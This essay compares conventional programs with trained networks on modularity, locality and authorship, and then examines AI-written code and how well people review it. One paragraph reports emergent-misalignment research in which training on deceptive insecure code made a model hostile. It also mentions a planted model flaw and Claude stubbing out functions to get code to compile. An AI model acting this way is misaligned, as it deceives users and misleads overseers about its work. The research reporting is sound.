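Information hiding is hard to do perfectly even in a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. Parnas admitted that he had specified the order in which the shifting module lists its lines, even though other modules didn't need to know it and specifying it ruled out some better designs. He also said it was his subjective judgment that people can study the second version one module at a time.

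Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, had already given a more general account of why anyone can study a complex system in parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly inside themselves and only weakly with one another. His example is a well-insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. With invented temperatures for two rooms of two cubicles each, it behaves like this:

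| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 10° and 30° | 50° and 70° |
| Some hours later | 20° and 20° | 60° and 60° |
| Some days later | 40° and 40° | 40° and 40° |

Over a few hours, you can predict the temperatures in room 1 while ignoring room 2. Over days the rooms affect each other, but one thermometer per room is then enough to make predictions. Simon pointed out that very few conceivable systems have this property, though it is common in nature.

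Simon explained this with a story about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch of 1,000 parts as a single unit, and it falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of those, so he loses only a little work at each interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times longer than Hora to finish a watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Systems with stable intermediate parts are therefore likely to appear first, whether or not anyone designs them.

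Being grown doesn't by itself mean that a network has no modules. But the watchmaker argument may not apply to training. Developers save all the weights and continue from there after an interruption, so progress is kept even without stable groups of parts. And, as Amodei notes, nothing about how models learn or operate is optimized to be legible to humans.

Software fits Simon's description only loosely. Modules in a good program have narrow connections, but what passes through a narrow connection can have a large effect. Cloudflare's database passed only one short file to its bot detection, and when that file grew too long, websites around the world went down.

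### How far a change can reach

Directory names and diagrams show how programmers meant to divide a program. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) maps the dependencies between parts of the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser to find out how separate those parts actually are. One of its measures, propagation cost, is the share of the system that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect, directly or through other files.

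In a five-file version of the delivery app, the ordering screen and the receipt both use the tip calculation, the tip calculation uses the order total, and the order total uses the vouchers. A change to the voucher file can therefore affect all five files, but a change to the receipt affects only the receipt. Later, the company lets vouchers cover tips, so the voucher file starts to use the tip calculation.

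| File changed | Files it can affect | After the new feature |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | 5 | 5 |
| Order total | 4 | 5 |
| Tips | 3 | 5 |
| Ordering screen | 1 | 1 |
| Receipt | 1 | 1 |
| Total, out of 5 × 5 = 25 | 14 | 17 |
| Propagation cost | 56% | 68% |

Adding one connection raised the propagation cost by 12 percentage points. It also created a cycle, because vouchers now depend on tips, tips on the order total, and the order total on vouchers. An engineer can no longer fully understand any of these three files without the other two.

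Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, looked for such cycles in 1,286 releases of 17 applications. They called the largest group of mutually dependent files the core. It made up between 1 and 75 percent of a system's files, with a median of 9 percent. These are some of the most recent releases they examined:

| System | Files | Files in the core | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
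| Mozilla | 5,899 | 157 | 2.7% |
| Linux kernel | 8,414 | 621 | 7.4% |
| Darwin (basis of Apple's OS X) | 5,685 | 939 | 16.5% |
| Open Solaris | 12,949 | 3,310 | 25.6% |
| Berkeley DB | 299 | 146 | 48.8% |

Three of these are operating systems, so a program's purpose cannot explain the whole difference. In all five pairs the researchers compared, the commercial program had a larger core than an open-source program of similar size and purpose. The researchers suggest that developers who share an office can cope with tangled code by talking to one another, while volunteers scattered around the world can't.

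The core was often hard to see. In one version of Linux, the core's 118 files were spread over eight of the ten top-level directories, so changing one file could affect another in a part of the system that looked unrelated. The researchers found no summary statistic that reliably showed whether a system had a large core, so they had to trace the indirect dependencies.

Engineers can make a program's files less dependent on one another. In an early version of Mozilla, a change to any of the 561 core files, or to any file they relied on, could affect 1,009 files, about 60 percent of the system. The core files and those they relied on made up 46 percent of all files. Later in 1998, Mozilla's developers redesigned the program to make it easier for outside contributors to work on, and that share fell to 18 percent.

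These figures measure what a change could affect, and most changes affect far less. Rewording a comment in a core file, for example, affects nothing. The method also misses some real connections because it counts only one file's use of another's code. It would miss that the fraud check for tips of exactly $100 relies on the limit in the tipping file. The 17 applications are also not a random sample.

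The method gives an odd result for a neural network. In a simple network of 100 layers, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, a change to a unit can reach every later layer, so the propagation cost is close to 50 percent. But no unit depends on a later one, so the network has no cycles and therefore no core. Baldwin and colleagues' classification would call it "hierarchical", like the late version of Mozilla. A software file usually has a purpose before anyone counts its connections, but a network's units may have no purpose that people can state, and counting their connections doesn't provide one.

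Researchers have found modules of a different kind in networks. Amodei describes early work on image classifiers that found a unit that detects cars from the output of wheel detectors below it. The unit has a recognizable job and a few understandable inputs. In language models, superposition makes such neurons rare, so researchers have to look for modules among features instead. OpenAI's sparse networks show that developers can also train a network to have more separate parts, much as Mozilla's developers redesigned their code to have them, though so far only in small models.

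### Mud and climate models

According to Foote and Yoder's *Big Ball of Mud*, the most common architecture in practice is the "big ball of mud", a casually structured system whose organization is "dictated more by expediency than design". A passage quoted in Exception Not Found's *Big Ball of Mud* describes duct tape, repeated quick repairs and information "shared promiscuously among distant elements of the system". The claim that this architecture is the most common rests on how experienced programmers see their field rather than on a count of systems. Still, the delivery app could become such a system if every new feature read the order total from wherever was handy.

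A ball of mud results from neglect, so better programmers with more time could presumably have avoided it. Climate models are a stronger challenge to modularity, because scientists carefully build them in parts and still may not be able to study each part on its own.

Climate models contain more than a million lines of code, and no individual scientist fully understands one, according to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025). Size can't be the whole reason, because a person reading full-time at five seconds a line could finish a million lines in about eight months. The Linux kernel is about 32 times that length.

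Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that climate models are so complex that they are extremely difficult or even impossible to understand analytically. If a model's results are wrong, scientists struggle to attribute the error to a particular component. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) explains that Lenhard and Winsberg blame "fuzzy modularity", in which the modules interact in such complex ways that the boundaries between them no longer help scientists locate the error.

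*Holism, or the erosion of modularity* (Lenhard, 2018) traces this to three techniques that modelers can't entirely avoid. The first is parameterization. Some processes, such as those in clouds, happen on too small a scale for the model to represent directly, so modelers use a sub-model to estimate their combined effect on each cell of the model's grid (O'Loughlin, 2023, *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*). The second is tuning, in which modelers adjust uncertain numbers until the results of the whole model look right. The third is kludging, which means adding patches that work but lack a good theoretical justification.

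The delivery app can show what tuning does to modules. Suppose it estimates delivery times by adding a kitchen module's estimate to a driving module's:

```
                    kitchen   driving   total
reality                20        15       35
first version          25        15       40
after tuning           25        10       35
kitchen corrected      20        10       30
```

The first version's delivery estimates are five minutes too long. The engineers don't know why, so they adjust the driving module until the total is right. Later, somebody corrects the kitchen module, and the app's estimates become five minutes too short. Each module has a clear name and a narrow connection to the rest, but the driving module still contains a correction for the kitchen module's old mistake. An engineer who reads only the driving module can't explain why it uses 10.

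In the delivery app, engineers could time the kitchen and the drive separately. Climate modelers can't always test components separately, because they often have only measurements of the combined result. Some recent models gave inappropriate values for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Fixing High-ECS Models* asks whether the difficulty of judging components separately really prevents scientists from finding the causes and repairing the models piece by piece. Lenhard and Winsberg's argument doesn't settle this, since a component that is hard to judge in general may still be found responsible for a particular error.

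The distinction between code and weights is also less clear for tuned numbers. A number in a cloud formula has a name and a physical meaning, so it has an author in a way that a weight doesn't. But modelers chose its value because it improved the whole model's results, which is roughly how a training program sets a weight.

### Finding the part responsible

Engineers use an efficient method called bisection to find the change that caused a fault. Suppose the delivery app worked last month, loses drivers' money today, and has changed 1,000 times in between. An engineer tests the version in the middle. If it works, the change that caused the fault is in the later half, and otherwise it is in the earlier half. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so ten tests are enough, because 2^10 = 1,024. The change they find is usually a few lines long, and they can read and undo it.

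Bisection works only if the engineer can reproduce the fault and every version since the fault first appeared also has it. The change it finds may only have exposed an older mistake, as when a bug fix in broccoli-plugin revealed a conflict almost three years old. A sequence of events caused the AWS outage, and every program involved had been working correctly for some time. Locality in software is therefore a strong tendency with well-known exceptions.

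Developers who save a network's weights at regular intervals during training can search them in the same way, and may find roughly when a behavior appeared. But a training step typically changes a large share of the weights, so knowing the step doesn't narrow the search to a small part of the network. It does identify the text used in that step, though the effect of that text depends on everything the network had already learned.

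Researchers have also tried to find where models store individual facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*) looked for the layers that mattered most when a language model recalled a fact, then altered the weights of one layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A year later, Hase and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*) found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored poorly predicted which layer was best to edit. So although such an edit resembles changing a line of code, its success doesn't show that the researchers had found where the fact was stored.

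If a restaurant moves, a food delivery company changes one address in its database, and every screen that reads that record shows the new address. If part of the app kept its own copy, a few screens will be wrong, but no other restaurant's address will change. A language model has no single record behind all its answers about the Eiffel Tower. If engineers edit its weights to move the tower to Rome, the model may say the tower is in Rome but still recommend it to someone planning a weekend in Paris.

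The most striking evidence against locality comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on examples in which an assistant answers programming questions with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The model sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the examples contained the same kind of code, but the users had asked for insecure code for a class on security, and the training didn't have the same broad effect. The code alone therefore can't explain the result, and the model apparently learned something more general from examples of an assistant deceiving its users.

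A small change to an ordinary program can have broad effects too. If a programmer replaces the 100 that converts cents to dollars with 10, every price in the app is wrong. But the programmer can first search for every line that uses the number. The resulting list may be incomplete, because other programs can depend on undocumented behavior, but it is a good start. Reading the insecure code examples one by one would not have produced a list of the other answers that training on them would change.

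A later OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reported that such training strengthened a small number of internal features, including one associated with morally dubious characters, and that adjusting these features could increase or reduce the harmful answers. So although the behavior appeared in many contexts, much of it seems to have depended on a few internal features.

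There is other evidence of localized parts. Anthropic's researchers strengthened a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei describes a circuit that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. In an Anthropic exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

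Coverage is still poor. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3 percent of the total. A codebase would be in worse condition than any of the 1960s government systems if its engineers could find only 3 percent of its functions.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

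In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing the algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened on a particular run. AWS's engineers lacked the last kind of knowledge until they had reconstructed the night of the outage. Researchers with access to a network's weights can record every number in a run, and they know the code that does the arithmetic, but they mostly don't know the algorithm by which the network gets from the question to the answer.

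Florian Boge (2022), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, distinguishes not knowing how a model works from not knowing what it has learned. A climate model may be opaque in the first way because its parts interact so much. But its developers decided that one variable stands for air temperature, and it keeps that meaning however complex the interactions become. With a trained network, people also have to find out what the variables are.

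The best argument that programs and trained weights differ in kind is that people can make sense of a program by reading it. Size and entanglement make a conventional program slow to understand, but every step of the work is possible. Someone who reads one line of the Linux kernel has learned something, and after 22½ years they would have read all of it, though they would have forgotten much and misread some. Someone who read weights at the same speed would have no idea what the numbers meant.

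Parnas noted that his two versions of the index program might be identical once assembled into machine instructions and still be substantially different systems, because people use the machine instructions only to run the program and use other forms of it to change and understand it. On this view, a program's modularity is mostly in its source code, and a network has only the form that runs. A reverse engineer without source code is in a similar position to someone studying a network, but can look up what each instruction means in a manual.

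Those who think programs and trained weights differ only in degree can reply that a line of code is meaningful only in a weak sense. A reader of the tuned driving module knows that it uses 10 minutes but not why, and a programmer in a ball of mud may understand every line of a file and still be unable to predict what a change to it will do. Simon observed that a person can believe the parts of a complex system explain the whole and still be "a pragmatic holist", because working out the whole from the parts is too hard. Someone who has to decide today whether a system is safe may lack an explanation because there is too little time to work it out or because the parts have no meaning, but the reason matters little to that decision.

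They can also point out that sparse models are easier to explain than dense ones, and that training could presumably produce many cases in between. Amodei writes that AI is opaque in a way that "fundamentally differs from traditional software", but in the same essay he bets strongly that interpretability will be able to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. The two statements are compatible, since a problem can be new in kind and still be solvable. But if he is right, the difference will matter far less in practice.

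Of the three properties, authorship looks like a difference in kind. Nobody chose the individual weights, so even if researchers discover what every weight does, they won't find a person's reason for putting it there. For modularity and locality, the evidence better fits a difference of degree, though a large one. Software ranges from the seL4 kernel to tuned climate models, and networks range from sparse circuits for quotation marks to commercial models in which most features are still unidentified. It is hard to say whether a tuned climate model is easier to take apart than a sparse circuit for quotation marks.

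Future results could count against either view. Suppose researchers translate an ordinary dense model into a description of named parts, and people who have never worked with the model use the description to predict the model's answers to new prompts and the side effects of changing a part. If they do this about as well as programmers can for an unfamiliar codebase, it would be very hard to defend the claim that weights lack meaningful parts.

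If the obstacle is mainly size, a dense network with a few thousand weights and a simple, well-understood task should be about as readable as a short program once the methods have matured. If such networks are still hard to read, or if equally good methods keep dividing the same network into different and incompatible sets of parts, size was never the main obstacle. So far, researchers have been able to explain many individual connections in sparse networks but not in Pythia-70m, a dense model that is tiny by commercial standards. This is some evidence that weights differ from programs in kind, but Pythia-70m has 70 million weights, far more than the small networks that would decide the matter.

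## Does the difference survive when AI writes the code?

The difference in authorship depends on people writing the programs. But at some companies, AI models, which are themselves trained networks, now write most of the code.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged (accepted into its codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and made the count itself. It counted only merged lines that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders have estimated 90 percent or more when scripts and experiments are included. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had predicted the 90 percent figure in March 2025, and about seven months later Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed it.

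Figures for other companies are lower, and some are older. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30 percent of the company's code, and a study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the period it covers, 17 percent of their pull requests (proposed sets of changes) contained traceable AI use. Code that a programmer copies from a chatbot may leave no trace, so the true share is probably higher. The sources also use different units (lines, functions and pull requests), so their figures don't show how far ahead Anthropic is.

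### Faster work without better understanding

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who work faster with AI also understand the codebase better. Fifteen graduate students had 30 minutes each to add two features to an unfamiliar sports web application of 3,818 lines. They built the first without help and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. After each feature, they took a quiz about the codebase that included questions about how the application would behave without a certain block of code.

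| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first part of the feature | 21.4 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Quiz score, out of 15 | 7.86 | 7.27 |

With Copilot, the students worked much faster and got more right, but showed no better understanding of the code. Their quiz scores dropped slightly, which could easily be chance (p = 0.59). Scores varied by about three points from person to person, so a study of 15 people could also have missed a modest gain or loss. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, so familiarity may have hidden some loss of understanding.

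Among students using Copilot, high scorers went back 4.7 times as often as low scorers to look at the code after writing some of it. Low scorers spent 24 percent of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 8 percent for high scorers. Checking the code may have helped the high scorers understand it, or students who were better to begin with may work that way.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had just produced. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand and produced another by chatting with a language model, without knowing that a test of understanding would follow. The experimenter then planted errors in both pieces, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. On average, participants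 finished the search 20 percent faster in the code they had written by hand, and found 11 percent more of the errors. Comprehension was significantly lower among those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task. But each piece was a single function, and participants searched it in the same session, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people understand a large system a year later.

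Oertel and colleagues summarize three other experiments with mixed results. In one, 52 developers learned a new library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. In another, students who built a website with a coding agent remembered less about their code and knew less about what its parts were for than students who used a chatbot. The third, with 21 participants, found no major difference.

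White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, found no loss either. Twenty students read Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, with or without an AI chatbot to explain them, then took a quiz without it. Most scores were near the maximum either way, so the quiz was too easy to reveal much of a difference. The students also had to press a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated. They reacted 11 percent more slowly when they had the chatbot, a sign of greater mental effort, but did not rate the work as harder.

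Most of these studies used students and small programs, and they don't show that AI help always reduces understanding. They found losses mostly among people who left the writing to the AI. These people also feel less ownership of the code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45 percent of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81 percent for students who had only Google.

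### More changes than people can review

If the person who submits a change hasn't studied it, a reviewer may be the first to do so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, and by the end of the study it labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

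| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by another person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by another person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline. AI accounts for only part of that increase, and He and colleagues' main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46. They also checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to game the target, but the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

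Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Colleagues commented on roughly 39 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, and on 65 of the corresponding 310 in April 2026. They did more reviewing than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes. But developers can only undo a change after somebody notices a problem, and the netfilter error in the Linux kernel went unnoticed for 19 years. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

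AI isn't the only reason changes go unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits* found that the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

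Where people do review the extra code, the work tends to fall on those who know the system best. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, 2025) found that after Copilot arrived, the core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5 percent more code and produced 19 percent less of their own.

Anthropic also describes human review as a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to its codebase. When the company tested it on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. The tool is still useful, because human engineers had missed the bugs it caught.

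### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most extreme published case is Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and he was tired of fixing the crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in doing so. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with himself as the only supervising engineer. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model Anthropic had not yet released.

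The finished change added about a million lines. At five seconds a line, reading them would take 175 working days. Sumner relied on several other checks:

1. He and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448.
2. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
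3. Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude then repaired.
4. Bun's existing tests had to pass on every platform. On Linux there were about 60,000 of them, making 1.4 million individual checks.
5. Sumner watched the process and read many of the files next to the originals. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of the code. At one point, for example, Claude was replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones.

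The translation still introduced 19 known errors, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. A line from the delivery app can illustrate one of them:

```
assert(charge(card, tip) == OK);          // Zig
debug_assert!(charge(card, tip) == OK);   // Rust
```

The Zig line charges the card and checks that the charge succeeded. Rust leaves debug_assert! and everything inside its parentheses out of the released version, so an app with the charge inside debug_assert! would charge cards during testing but not after release. In Bun, a mistake like this sometimes stopped web pages from updating while a developer was editing them.

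Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping it. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the new version behaved better than the old one under its conditions. It also said that the translated code still needs review, and that engineers should rework parts of it in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

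Bun was a favorable case. The old code specified what the new code should do, a large set of tests could check it, and Sumner already knew the design because he had created it. He says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the translation. A company that asks AI for a new delivery app starts with no old code, no tests and nobody who knows the design.

### Is unread code a new problem?

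Naur thought that a program dies when the people who hold its theory leave. If AI writes a program and nobody studies it, nobody has ever held a theory of it. Some researchers call the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand "cognitive debt", because the time saved writing the code may be needed later when someone has to repair it. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that deep knowledge of the code helps them fix problems in a live service faster. One Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

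People often reply that programmers never understood the layers beneath their code. Nobody at the delivery company reads the ten machine instructions that calculate a tip, because the programmers trust the compiler. On this view, source code is becoming another layer that people can leave to a tool.

The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks. Apart from cases such as undefined behavior, the C standard determines what a compiled program must do, so a programmer can know what the compiler's instructions will do without reading them. Many people also use the same compiler, so a fix to it benefits all of them. A request to an AI model is much less exact. "Let customers tip the restaurant too" doesn't specify whether the $100 limit applies to each tip or to both together. The model may produce code for one reading today and the other tomorrow, so checking its code once doesn't show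 that the next version will be right. Sumner could leave so much code unread because he had the old program and its tests, which were more precise than a request.

Others point out that AI also helps people understand code. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), practitioners reported gains mainly in writing and understanding code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers who used it answered 90 percent of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65 percent for those who used an ordinary AI chatbot. Both groups had AI, so the experiment shows that the form of the explanation matters, but it doesn't show whether either group did better than it would have without AI.

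Such tools could be most useful for code whose authors have left. A new engineer at the delivery company could ask one where the app limits tips and what else depends on the limit, then check the answer in the code. But if nobody recorded why the limit is $100, the tool's explanation would only be a guess.

### Code without a human author

AI-written code weakens the difference in authorship, but how much depends on what people asked for. If an engineer tells a model to limit tips to $100 because the payment company rejects larger charges, the limit has a human reason, even though no human typed the line. If the engineer asks only for "sensible checks" and the model picks $100, a person had a reason for wanting a limit but not for that number. If nobody asked for a limit, the line may have no human reason behind it.

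The model can give a reason when asked, but that reason may be no more accurate than Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. Companies can preserve the human reasons by keeping the requests with the code. Sumner's translation guide served a similar purpose and may have recorded more of the thinking behind the new code than many human teams write down.

The other differences depend less on who wrote the code. The line that limits tips to 10,000 cents means the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it, and the proof about the tip calculation holds either way. An engineer can still read the line, test it with a large order, find the change that introduced it and replace it without retraining anything.

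Modularity and locality could still suffer if AI writes tangled code. He and colleagues cite studies in which code became more complex after developers adopted AI tools. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Either way, engineers can reorganize tangled code, or have an AI model do so and run the tests again.

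AI makes Langdon's description more accurate, because people know less of the code they are responsible for. Welsh's point that they could find out by looking still holds, but only if somebody has time to look. At the company He and colleagues studied, coworkers had stopped reviewing about a third of the changes.
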